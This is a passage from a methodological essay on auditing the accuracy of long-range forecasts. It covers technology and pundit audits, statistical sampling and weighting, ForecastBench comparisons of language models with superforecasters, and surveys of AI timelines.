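Forecast length doesn't explain the difference either. Fye and colleagues removed forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers, so their 14 percent figure covers forecasts of roughly 11 to 20 years. Mullins found 33 percent over the same range.

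The definition of a guess matters more for how each study worded its conclusion. By Mullins's formula, a guess succeeds 13 percent of the time at 11 years and 22 percent at 20. A hit rate of 14 percent is near the bottom of that range, so a modest change in the formula could change the conclusion from "worse than a guess" to "about the same." But the definition can't explain why one team counted 14 successes per 100 forecasts and the other 33, even though both used the 30 percent rule.

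The documents are therefore the most likely explanation. The 19-point gap is much smaller than the spread between individual reports in Mullins's study, where the RAND report scored 16 percent. The results for expert opinion also suggest this. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen, though not when. In Mullins's study, only 19 of 58 expert-opinion forecasts came true at any time, compared with 52 of 78 from quantitative trend analysis. If the method determined accuracy, expert opinion should not rank best in one study and worst in the other.

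Both teams published spreadsheets of their sources and forecasts, so someone could test this explanation by comparing the two sets document by document.

Muehlhauser is not convinced by either study's model of random guessing, because long-range forecasts rarely come with a fixed list of possible answers. Mullins's model also assumes that every event will happen within 59 years, which is too generous to the guesser for an event such as human hibernation. And it assumes that the guesser knows nothing about current trends, which makes the baseline too easy to beat for forecasts of population or energy use.

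For many economic forecasts, an auditor could get a better benchmark than random guessing by running a simple statistical model on the data available when the forecast was made. *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* reports that, for some kinds of economic variables, simple models gave reasonably reliable ranges even 10 and 25 years ahead. A forecaster who can't beat such a model has added little, even if they do much better than random guessing.

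### Two panels of clinicians

Two other audits each scored every prediction from a single expert panel. Both panels used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and can then revise their own. In 1981, Parente and Anderson-Parente's panel considered 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Kott and Perconti report that 13 of the 18 predictions (72 percent) had proved correct after thirty years.

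Nobody picked these 18 predictions for having come true, but the sample is small. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 13 right about 5 percent of the time. A forecaster who always said "no change" might also have beaten the panel. If all five of the panel's mistakes were developments that it expected and that never came, then 14 of the 18 developments did not happen, and that forecaster would have scored 78 percent.

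In *A 30-year retrospective case analysis in the Delphi of cognitive rehabilitation therapy*, Finley and Parente (2019) checked predictions that 50 professionals made in 1987 about 31 possible developments in their field. About 80 percent of the predictions were accurate, but the wrong ones were significantly more likely to expect developments that did not happen than to miss ones that did. Parente had run the 1987 panel himself, and researchers are probably keener to revisit a panel they remember as successful.

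### Military technology in 2020

Kott and Perconti, who worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, reported a much higher hit rate than Albright or Mullins did. They searched for works published between 1990 and 2000 about warfare in 2020, and excluded those that were vague about the technology or the date. Five sources remained: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book, the findings of an Army planning project, and a novel. They extracted 81 statements, and ten senior Army scientists judged whether each technology existed. The average score was 0.76, where 1 means entirely true.

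Their selection rules removed many of the statements most likely to cause trouble: those too vague to assess, too secret to check, or specific to naval or air warfare. They also deleted the forecasters' caveats, so "possible, if research goes well" became "will be available." That could have lowered the forecasters' scores, but it also gave them full credit for a technology they had only called possible.

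The choice of the novel is a little worrying, because Kott and Perconti praise its "uncanny accuracy" and might not have found it, or kept it, if its weapons had looked silly by 2018.

Their standard for success was also easy to meet. A technology counted, even if it was not common, as long as anyone in any developed country had tested a working system, offered one for sale or used one experimentally by 2020. Arriving too early carried no penalty. Kott and Perconti point out that 0.76 is far higher than the 14 percent that Fye and colleagues found, but the forecasts in the Fye study had to come true close to a particular date.

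Of the 423 forecasts in Mullins's data, 152 (36 percent) came true within the permitted period, but 236 (56 percent) had come true at some time.

| Audit | What counted as correct | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues, over 10 years | Happened within 30% of the forecast's length | 14% |
| Mullins | Same | 36% |
| Mullins, same forecasts | Happened at any time | 56% |
| Albright | Good prediction, happened by 2000 | 45% |
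| Parente and Anderson-Parente | Happened, or did not, as predicted | 72% |
| Kott and Perconti | Working system anywhere by 2020 | 76% |

The three audits that looked at computing each found it easier to forecast than other technologies. In Kott and Perconti's study, forecasts about sensing, cyber warfare and command scored 0.87 on average, compared with 0.65 for weapons, vehicles and protection. Albright found a similar gap, as did Fye and colleagues for computers and robots. The auditors chose their forecasts in very different ways, so selection is unlikely to have produced the same pattern each time. But all three studied decades in which computers improved steadily, so the pattern might not last if progress became less regular.

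Combining forecasters can also inflate the overall accuracy score. One of Kott and Perconti's sources predicted that there would be no laser weapons on ground or air vehicles by 2020, while two others predicted aircraft with lasers able to destroy other aircraft. At least one side was bound to be mostly right, however the technology developed.

Kott and Perconti consider a more serious limitation to be that they did not count the technologies that appeared without anyone predicting them. Suppose about 62 of the 81 forecasts came true, but 200 important military technologies emerged by 2020. The five sources together would have foreseen fewer than a third of them, and an army that relied on those sources would have been surprised by the rest. To measure how many technologies the forecasts missed, an auditor would have to list those that mattered in 2020 and look for each one in the old forecasts.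 None of the audits of official and technical reports did so.

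## Drawing forecasters and forecasts at random

Because Open Philanthropy chose Mullins's reports by judgment, nobody can calculate how much the hit rate she found might have changed with a different set. If Open Philanthropy had drawn the reports at random from a long list, she could have estimated the hit rate for the whole list with a margin of error. In Meng's terms, a random draw makes the correlation between being selected and being correct zero on average, and the margin of error reflects how far from zero that correlation is likely to be by chance.

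### How many forecasts an auditor needs

If an auditor draws *n* forecasts independently and a share *p* of them are correct, the usual 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

If the auditor repeated the draw many times, about 95 percent of the results would fall within this margin of the true hit rate. The margin is widest when half the forecasts are correct. A margin of 10 percentage points either way then takes about 96 forecasts, and a margin of 5 points takes about 384. Halving the margin always takes four times as many forecasts. The size of the archive hardly matters unless the auditor draws a large part of it, so 96 forecasts give almost the same margin for an archive of 100,000 as for one of 5,000.

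These numbers assume that each forecast is a separate piece of evidence. Forecasts by one person usually aren't, because one mistaken belief can spoil several of them. If the auditor takes *m* forecasts from each person, and *r* is the correlation between the results of two forecasts by the same person, the effective number of forecasts is the total divided by

1 + (m − 1)r

Suppose an auditor scores 30 forecasts from each of 20 people and *r* is 0.1. The divisor is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9, so the 600 forecasts provide only as much information as about 154 independent ones. The table shows other ways to divide the work, with *r* still at 0.1 and half the forecasts correct.

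| People | Forecasts each | Total | Worth | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 600 | 154 | 8 points |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 183 | 7 points |
| 60 | 10 | 600 | 316 | 6 points |
| 200 | 3 | 600 | 500 | 4 points |

Scoring more forecasts by the same 20 people soon adds little information. Even an unlimited number from each person would give no more information than 200 independent forecasts. An auditor who wants to know about forecasters in general should therefore score a few forecasts each from many people.

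### Weighting forecasts with unequal chances

A draw can be random without giving every forecast the same chance of selection. Suppose an archive holds 1,000 forecasts by famous authors and 4,000 by obscure ones, and the auditor draws 100 from each group. Each forecast by a famous author has a 1 in 10 chance of selection, compared with 1 in 40 for the others. If 60 of the famous authors' sampled forecasts and 30 of the others are correct, the raw hit rate is 90 out of 200, or 45 percent. This overstates the hit rate for the whole archive because famous authors wrote half of the sampled forecasts but only a fifth of those in the archive.

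The correction is to weight each forecast by one divided by its chance of selection. Each famous author's forecast then stands for 10 in the archive, and each obscure author's for 40:

(60 × 10 + 30 × 40) / (100 × 10 + 100 × 40) = 1,800 / 5,000 = 36%

Weighting works only if the auditor knows each forecast's chance of being selected and none of those chances is zero. A convenience sample fails the first condition because nobody knows how likely a particular forecast was to come to the auditor's attention.

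### Forecasts that were never on the list

A random draw can't include anything missing from the list it is drawn from. Suppose a list covers 80 percent of the forecasts in a population because the records of the rest are lost, and 40 percent of the forecasts drawn from it are correct. As with Mullins's unverified forecasts, the hit rate for the whole population can only be given as a range, from 32 percent if all the lost forecasts were wrong to 52 percent if they were all correct. Drawing ten times as many forecasts would give a more precise hit rate for the list, but the range for the population would still be 20 points wide.

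Forecasts that are too vague to score leave a similar gap, however many the auditor draws.

### Twenty-six American commentators

Audits that draw pundits at random seem to be rare. In one, five students at Hamilton College in New York scored American political commentators in 2011. Their paper, *Are Talking Heads Blowing Hot Air?* (Donaldson, Doubleday and colleagues), covers predictions from September 2007 to December 2008, a period that included a presidential election.

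The sampling frame was a list of 56 people that combined 22 of the most widely read newspaper columnists (ten liberals, ten conservatives and two independents) with the 36 guests who had appeared at least five times on three Sunday talk shows. Two people were in both groups. A random number generator assigned five names to each student. If someone had made fewer than five testable predictions, the student replaced them with another random name. The students planned to read 20 randomly chosen columns by each columnist. For television guests, they read every transcript, or a random 20 if there were more than 20.

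The students drew both the people and the columns at random, but the replacement rule excluded any commentator who was careful never to say anything testable, which limits what the sample represents. The study also departed slightly from its plan. Five names for each of five students makes 25 people, but the study covers 26, and the students read 30 columns by Maureen Dowd of the New York Times instead of 20.

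The students counted 472 predictions, but their tallies for the 26 people add up to 436, with 229 right, 130 wrong and 77 hedged. The hit rate is 53 percent with hedged predictions in the denominator and 64 percent without them.

The margin of error on the 53 percent is about 9 points for a large population of similar commentators. It is smaller for the list of 56, about 7 points, because the students scored almost half of the people on it. Both margins are larger than the 5 points or so that 436 independent predictions would give, because the tallies imply a correlation of about 0.11 between predictions by the same person, and a few people made far more predictions than the rest.

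The pooled figure should also be weighted. If a columnist wrote 100 columns during the period and the students read 20, each prediction they found stands for about five. If they read every transcript of a guest's appearances, each of that guest's predictions stands only for itself. Weighting would hardly change the result here, because the 12 newspaper columnists were right 51 percent of the time and the other 14 people 54 percent.

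The 64 percent hit rate that Donaldson and colleagues report for definite predictions has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the true rate is probably above 50 percent, even though they conclude that commentators are no better than a coin flip. The students scored each person from −10 to 10 by subtracting wrong predictions from right ones, dividing by the total and multiplying by ten. They noticed that people with more predictions tended to score closer to zero, and expected everyone else's scores to fall as more data came in. But small samples produce more extreme scores in both directions, so this pattern is no reason to expect the average score to fall.

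They also report that six people did significantly better than a coin flip and four did significantly worse. One of the four was the columnist George Will, who was right 18 times and wrong 14. He was rated worse than a coin flip because the test counted his 16 hedged predictions as misses. The students also calculated the chance of getting exactly 18 right, whereas the standard test uses the chance of getting 18 or fewer. With that test, Will's result is not significant even if hedges count as misses.

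A coin flip is a poor baseline because many of the predictions were easy. Dowd, for example, predicted that large numbers of American troops would stay in Iraq for a long time.

The students' most striking finding was that liberals predicted more accurately than conservatives. About two thirds of the predictions concerned the election, which the Democrats won, and many were expressions of loyalty. Senator Lindsey Graham, a close ally of the Republican candidate John McCain, repeatedly predicted that McCain would win, and got 27 of his 41 predictions wrong. The liberals' advantage remained when the students left out predictions about the November election. But the students had drawn only the people at random, and not the years, so the margin of error applies to other commentators in the same 16 months. It can't be used to judge who would have done better around an election that the Republicans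 won. Donaldson and colleagues are rightly cautious about this.

An Australian audit, *The Predictive Power of Political Pundits*, searched all the transcripts of two political programs for the three months before the 2007 and 2010 elections. It found only 20 falsifiable forecasts in 32 hours of television, and 13 of them (65 percent) were correct, with a margin of error of about 21 points. At 20 forecasts per 32 hours, finding 96 would take more than 150 hours of television. An auditor who drew programs at random would need even more, because forecasts from the same program or pundit are related.

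### Random questions for people and language models

Drawing questions at random is easier than drawing people, because people can decline to take part. ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, draws its questions at random to compare language models with the public and with superforecasters. In *ForecastBench*, Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a bank of 6,435 questions from nine sources. Four are prediction markets and forecasting sites. The other five are data sources, such as a database of armed conflicts, from which software generates questions like whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10 percent.

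Every two weeks the organizers draw a new set of questions whose answers nobody knows yet. They aim for the same number from each source and spread each source's questions evenly over topics. The conflict database supplied 3,220 questions to the question bank and FRED, a database of US economic statistics, supplied 166, so a FRED question was roughly 19 times as likely to be drawn as a conflict question. This prevents one large source from dominating, but the average score then describes a balanced mix of questions, which may be easier or harder than the bank as a whole.

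In 2024 the organizers recruited 39 superforecasters, and 500 members of the public through Facebook advertisements and Prolific, a site for paid research participants. They did not draw either group at random. Each person received 20 random questions from a random subset of 200, and the organizers scored each group's median forecast. The margins of error therefore cover the choice of questions but not the choice of people, and a different 39 superforecasters might have done better or worse.

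These are the Brier scores from 2024, where lower is better. The last column is a recalculation that gives every forecast the same weight.

| | 422 forecasts on data questions | 76 forecasts on market questions | Official overall score | Every forecast weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | .118 | .074 | .096 | .111 |
| Public | .153 | .089 | .121 | .143 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model | .138 | .107 | .122 | .133 |

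The official score gives each of the two kinds of question half the total weight, so one market forecast counts as much as five or six data forecasts. Under that rule, the public narrowly beats the best model. If every forecast counts equally, the model clearly beats the public. The superforecasters come first under both rules. Neither rule is wrong, but anyone who cites the ranking should know that it depends on the weights.

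The 422 data forecasts are also clustered. They come from only about 110 questions, each of which the organizers asked about up to four different dates, so they provide less information than 422 independent forecasts would.

Language models have since caught up. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, and 17 systems ranked above them in preliminary results on data questions. The institute's earlier *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had put the superforecasters .017 ahead and projected parity for November 2026, about four months later than it was reported.

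The superforecasters last took part in July 2024, so they and the machines did not answer the same questions. To compare them, the institute adjusts for question difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market's error from each forecaster's. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that ForecastBench compares improving machines with people's performance at one point in the past.

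In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) recalculated these market scores from the published data. On the 57 of their market questions that had been resolved by August, the superforecasters had a Brier score of .083, compared with .100 for the market, a lead of .017. Cassi's system led the market by .022 on a different, later set of questions. The 95 percent confidence intervals are .002 to .035 for the superforecasters' lead and .006 to .040 for Cassi's. These ranges overlap almost completely, so the data fit parity between the two much better than a win for either.

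Scoring only the questions that have resolved is also a form of selection. The superforecasters had 90 market questions, and the 33 missing from the results may differ from the 57 included. For example, a question about whether two countries will sign a treaty by 2030 can resolve early if they sign, but a "no" usually has to wait until 2030. Early results may therefore overrepresent events that happened. This bias could affect the two sides differently, because the superforecasters' questions have had two years to resolve and Cassi's only a few months.

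Market questions also mostly test whether a forecaster can improve on an already good forecast, because the organizers show forecasters the market price. On ForecastBench's current scale, always answering 50 percent scores 50. Dominus estimates that copying the price shown would score 70.9, while the superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was clearly better after a correction for testing so many at once.

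The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, which should make the comparison much fairer. The forecasting site Metaculus has also compared its own professional forecasters with bots on the same questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. Two contests with different questions and people produced much the same result, so it is less likely that either finding comes from a peculiar sample.

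Both contests cover only the kinds of question that people post on forecasting sites or that software can generate from data. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, agrees that AI now equals or beats the best people at traditional questions, and thinks the next task is to learn how far this extends to other kinds, such as conditional questions about how, for example, a Democratic election victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. Drawing more questions from the same nine sources would not show how well AI handles these other kinds.

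### An audit of one archive, step by step

Suppose an auditor wants to know how accurate the long-range technology forecasts of the 1960s were and has access to an archive of engineering and business magazines. The population is everyone who published a forecast in those magazines between 1960 and 1969 about technology at least ten years in the future.

The archive's index lists 4,000 authors but doesn't show which of them made forecasts, so the auditor puts all the names in random order and reads everything by the first 500. Searching for phrases like "by 1985" would be quicker, but it would miss forecasts in less definite language, which might be more or less accurate than the ones it found. A language model could do the first reading if people then checked a random selection of the articles in which it found no forecasts.

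Suppose 100 of the 500 authors made at least one qualifying forecast. These 100 are a random sample of the archive's forecasting authors, who probably number about 800. The auditor should not replace authors who turn out to be vague, because the audit should also measure vagueness.

Before scoring anything, the auditor registers the random order, the definition of a forecast, the allowance for late events, the baseline and the average to report. The auditor draws up to four forecasts at random from each author, for a total of, say, 320. The choice of average matters because some authors wrote much more than others. If an author made 40 forecasts, each has a 1 in 10 chance of selection, but if an author made only three, all of them are in the sample. This audit is about the typical author, so the auditor calculates a hit rate for each person and averages the 100 rates. To describe the typical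 forecast instead, the auditor would give each of the four forecasts drawn from the prolific author a weight of ten.

An assistant then copies each forecast onto a card with the year and enough context to understand it, but leaves out the names of the author and magazine, because a scorer who recognizes Arthur C. Clarke might score an unclear forecast in his favor. Two people score each card separately, and a third settles disagreements.

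For a baseline, the auditor makes a second random draw of 200 technologies that the same magazines described as under development. The assistant writes each one up as a forecast with a similar deadline and mixes these cards with the others, so the scorers can't tell which technologies an author had predicted. If an author has foresight, the technologies they predicted should succeed more often than those in the baseline.

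Suppose the results, averaged over authors, are as follows:

| | Authors' forecasts | Baseline technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 36% | 25% |
| Wrong | 44% | 75% |
| Too vague or impossible to check | 20% | 0% |

Leaving out the unscorable forecasts would give the authors a hit rate of about 45 percent. It is safer to report a range, from 36 percent if all the unscorable forecasts failed to 56 percent if they all came true. With 100 authors and a correlation of 0.1 between forecasts by the same person, the margin of error is about 6 points, which widens the range to 30–62 percent.

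That range is wide, but even if every unscorable forecast failed, the authors still beat the baseline by 11 points, with a margin of error of about 9. They probably had some foresight, though it might have been modest.

The result applies only to this archive. If the archive had lost magazine issues containing a tenth of the forecasting authors, including those authors would widen the bounds before sampling error from 36 and 56 percent to about 32 and 60. The auditor has no basis for a similar calculation about authors who published elsewhere or only gave lectures.

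### Searching the archive for a few skilled authors

A random draw of authors would miss most of the exceptional forecasters in the archive, so an auditor who wants to find them has to read the work of all 4,000 authors.

Four forecasts per author are also far too few, so the auditor should score every forecast each author made. The authors with the best records would then need a hold-out test on forecasts that came due later.

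Differences in forecast difficulty matter more in this search than in an audit of the average, because an author who made only safe predictions could top the ranking. The auditor should therefore compare each forecast with a baseline of similar difficulty. Registration and hidden authorship stay the same.

Bounds that treat unscorable forecasts as all wrong at one end and all right at the other would be useless for ranking individuals, so the auditor has to set a minimum number of scorable forecasts per person instead, such as 20. Most magazine writers probably made fewer than that, so the search could miss a brilliant forecaster who wrote only two articles.

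## AI timelines in collected statements, surveys and panels

Forecasts of when AI will match human abilities are harder to audit than old magazine forecasts because the event hasn't happened. As of December 2026, machines still can't do every job better and more cheaply than people. Researchers have therefore mostly compared AI forecasts with one another, and only recently began to score them on smaller milestones such as test results. The forecasts come from published statements, surveys, and panels of people who answer many questions.

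### Ninety-five published dates

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analyzed 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected the predictions by searching the literature for the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Their search resembles full-corpus extraction, but "the literature" has no clear boundary, so nobody can say what share of the predictions they found.

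Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint of a range and the median expert's answer in a survey. These rules can matter a lot. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which describes a later version of the list, points out that "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" probably mean much the same, but the midpoint rule could put them 50 years apart.

The dates varied widely, and gaps of 50 years between experts were common, but many predictions put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. These included 21 of the 62 predictions that Armstrong and Sotala attributed to experts (34 percent) and 13 of the other 33 (39 percent). They concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'. They also tested a popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. The theory fit the predictions poorly, as only 12 of 55 fell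 within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts was mistaken. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how people reached their predictions, with "expert authority" as one option. An expert who gave an argument therefore counted as a non-expert, while a journalist who relied on experts could count as an expert. Kurzweil and at least four others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that they made an error.

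Armstrong then sorted the predictions by who made them. In his table, AGI researchers are people who work directly on artificial general intelligence (AI that can handle any kind of problem), whereas most AI researchers work on narrower tasks.

| | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
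| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups seem to differ, but the samples are small. AI Impacts' edited version of the list has only 41 predictions made since 2000, 13 of them from AGI researchers.

### Always twenty years away

If people said in 1970 that AI was 20 years away, and other people said the same in 2010, they might all have been choosing a comfortable distance. A date about 20 years off makes the predictor's work seem relevant but is unlikely to embarrass them before they retire. But a constant distance can also be reasonable. Someone who thinks AI has a 3.4 percent chance of arriving in any given year will always expect even odds within 20 years:

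1 − (1 − 0.034)²⁰ ≈ 50%

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* makes a similar point, but still counts the lack of change as some evidence against the forecasters. That seems right, since they should have learned something from decades of research about how far away AI was.

Armstrong and Sotala also looked at the 15 predictions that had already failed. These resembled the full list, so they inferred that recent predictions probably suffer from the same errors. AI Impacts objects that this is a selection effect, because short predictions fail first. Suppose that every year from 1982 to 2011, one person predicted AI in 10 years, another in 20 and a third in 30. By 2012 the record would look like this:

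| Years ahead | Predictions made | Already failed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 20 |
| 20 | 30 | 10 |
| 30 | 30 | 0 |

The failed predictions were for dates 13 years ahead on average, compared with 20 for the full list, even though nobody's forecasting habits changed. If the failed predictions do resemble the full list, forecasting habits probably changed. That would be a reason not to assume that recent predictions share the old errors. But AI Impacts directly compared predictions from before and after 2000 and found them very similar. With only 15 failures, the resemblance Armstrong and Sotala saw may be a coincidence.

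### Early dates are more likely to reach print

AI Impacts cut the list from 95 predictions to 65. It removed duplicates, large surveys that had counted as one prediction, and repeat predictions by the same person within ten years, and added a few that were missing. The median date by Armstrong's method stayed at 2030. But editing the list can't add predictions that nobody published, and AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives several reasons to think that most of these gave later dates.

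People who expect AI soon have more reason to write about it, and publishers prefer alarming claims. Collectors can also record only one side of a disagreement. The original list included Kurzweil's bet that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which tests whether a machine can pass for human in conversation, but it left out Mitchell Kapor, who bet against him.

Even a careful collector of predictions can miss the later dates. AI Impacts imagines ten people writing books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of this century. Only those who expect it before 2050 will mention it. If their dates run from 2005 to 2095 in steps of ten years, the true median is 2050, but the median of the published dates is 2025.

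Someone who read only the published AI predictions from before 1980 would probably think that researchers of the time were much more optimistic than they were. The list of published predictions has six from that period, and all of them put AI less than 30 years ahead. But when the AI researcher Donald Michie polled British and American computer scientists in 1972, the median answer was 50 years. About ten times as many people took part in his poll as published the six predictions. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reprints his figures as percentages, but they add up to only 62, so they are probably numbers of people. If so, 25 of 62 expected to wait more than 50 years. The median is rough because Michie seems to have offered no choice between 20 and 50 years.

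AI Impacts also compared statements with seven later surveys of similar people. The survey dates ranged from 2 years earlier to 23 years later than those in the statements, and typically differed by roughly a decade or somewhat less. The true gap may be larger, because survey respondents usually named the year when they thought AI would become more likely than not, while someone who writes that AI will exist by 2060 may believe that it will exist by 2040.

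Surveys can still be biased, because optimists may be more likely to become AI researchers. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for people outside both AI and futurism. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* suggests that experts' dates may be decades too early for this reason, but notes that the experts might instead know more. Recent progress makes the AGI researchers' dates look better than they did when AI Impacts wrote this, but we can't tell from it whether they had better information or were optimists in a field that happened to do well.

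### Who answers surveys about AI

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The last column gives each group's median date for a 50% chance of this.

| Group | Invited | Answered | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 49% | 2048 |
| Two conferences on AGI | 111 | 65% | 2040 |
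| Greek AI association | About 250 | 10% | 2050 |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29% | 2050 |
| All | 549 | 31% | 2040 |

Participants in the AGI conferences strongly influenced the overall date of 2040, since they made up 20 percent of the people invited but 42 percent of those who answered. Members of the Greek association made up 46 percent of the people invited but only 15 percent of those who answered. Weighting each group by its size would probably have moved the overall date closer to 2050.

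Some people refused to answer because they disliked the question. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for criticizing AI, called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time." Müller and Bostrom worried that skeptics like him were missing, so they picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them to answer, and three did. The two from the most-cited group expected AI earlier than that group's median, and the other expected it later than the median for the philosophy conference. Three answers are far too few to show whether skeptics stayed away, and the people who gave in were presumably not the most determined refusers.

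Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report two much larger surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* and compare them with one from 2016. In 2022 they invited a random half of the researchers who had published at two leading AI conferences the year before, and 738 (17 percent) answered. In 2023 they invited everyone they could reach who had published at any of six leading conferences and journals, and 2,778 (15 percent) answered.

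| Even odds that machines could | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

A low response rate leaves room for a large error. If half of the respondents in 2023 expected some development by a certain year, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 7.5 to 92.5 percent.

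Grace and colleagues tried harder than Müller and Bostrom to get representative answers. They described the topic only as "the future of AI progress," so that people could not easily decide whether to take part based on their opinions. They also offered $50, after a pilot showed that payment raised the response rate. They looked up public information about 369 people who had answered and 589 who had not. Industry researchers were 61 percent as common among those who answered as among those who did not, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to answer. But most of the characteristics they checked had no significant link to people's views on the arrival or effects of AI.

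Enthusiasts do not seem to have dominated the sample either, since only 7.6 percent of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when AI would reach this level. These checks make a severe bias less likely, though some people may still have skipped the survey because of opinions that don't show up in public information.

Between 2022 and 2023, the date by which surveyed researchers expected AI to be able to do every task moved 13 years earlier. The addition of more conferences and journals to the survey can't explain the shift, because respondents who had published only at the new venues gave a date within about three months of the others'. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, so it seems likely that many researchers changed their minds.

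### How much the wording matters

Researchers surveyed in 2023 expected machines to be able to do every task by 2047 but every occupation by 2116. This is odd, because a machine that could do every task should also be able to do every job. If machines became able to do both in 2080, an auditor could use the first question to show that researchers had been too optimistic by 33 years, or the second to show that they had been too pessimistic by 36.

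Grace and colleagues also asked about dates in two ways. They gave half the respondents a probability, such as 50 percent, and asked how many years it would take to reach it. They gave the other half a number of years and asked for the probability. Respondents given the first version put even odds for every task 17 years away, and those given the second put them 34 years away. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so the difference can't come from who answered. This 17-year difference is larger than the largest gap between Müller and Bostrom's groups, which was ten years.

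Comparing surveys by different researchers is even riskier, because both the people and the wording change. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, 41 percent of 123 voters said machines would never be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Only 4 percent of Müller and Bostrom's respondents said the chance of machines doing most professions would never reach 50 percent. The difference may reflect a different audience, an easier goal or a real change of mind. The 2016 survey's date of 2061 is later than Müller and Bostrom's 2040, but this doesn't show that researchers became more pessimistic, because doing every task better and more cheaply than people is harder than doing most professions about as well.

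### Checking narrower tasks

The 2023 survey also asked about 39 narrower tasks, and auditors can check those forecasts much sooner. A task counted as feasible once a leading lab could get AI to do it within a year if it chose to. Respondents gave all but six of the tasks at least even odds of being feasible within ten years. One of the six was solving a long-standing unsolved problem in mathematics. Respondents expected AI to be able to do this about 20 years after it could write a best-selling novel.

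This milestone requires AI to solve the problem "without more input from humans," so it is unclear whether an auditor should count a proof that a mathematician and an AI found together. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used a problem of this kind, the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers, to illustrate how hard it is to predict when somebody will have a new insight.

Competition mathematics is easier to check, and AI improved at it quickly after the survey. Grace and colleagues mention an April 2024 report in which AI still trailed people in competition-level mathematics. Three months later, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

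The surveys do not clearly show whether researchers were too optimistic in earlier years. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked again about 18 tasks from the 2016 survey, and respondents gave later dates for 15 of them. But Grace and colleagues kept tasks on the list even if AI could arguably already do them, and they asked only about future years. If respondents in 2016 had correctly predicted that AI would master a task by 2020, respondents in 2023 still could not have given a date before 2023. Some of the later dates may therefore be for tasks that AI had already mastered.

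### Experts and superforecasters on AI progress

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), about dangers that could kill or permanently disempower humanity. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes two groups of participants, experts in relevant fields and superforecasters with a record of accuracy over short periods. According to Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages designed to reward accurate forecasts. The institute later reported the reverse, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.

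The superforecasters had earned their title through accurate forecasts on earlier questions, so the tournament was a hold-out test for them, though on less familiar subjects and over longer periods. The experts qualified through their knowledge of a subject, and nobody had tested their forecasting accuracy in the same way.

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. But the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* adds that participants underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters did so more than experts. Language models scored much higher than expected on MATH (competition mathematics problems), MMLU (multiple-choice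 questions on many academic subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the experts assigned an average probability of 24.6 percent to the AI outcomes that occurred, and the superforecasters assigned 9.7 percent. The experts were clearly less surprised, but this comparison includes only outcomes that happened, so it favors anyone who exaggerates, as in Lerch and colleagues' simulation. To judge which group forecast AI better, an auditor would also need to include AI developments that might have happened by 2025 but didn't.

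The experts did not do well in absolute terms either. A forecast of 24.6 percent for an event that happens gets a Brier score of .57, while a forecast of 50 percent would get .25.

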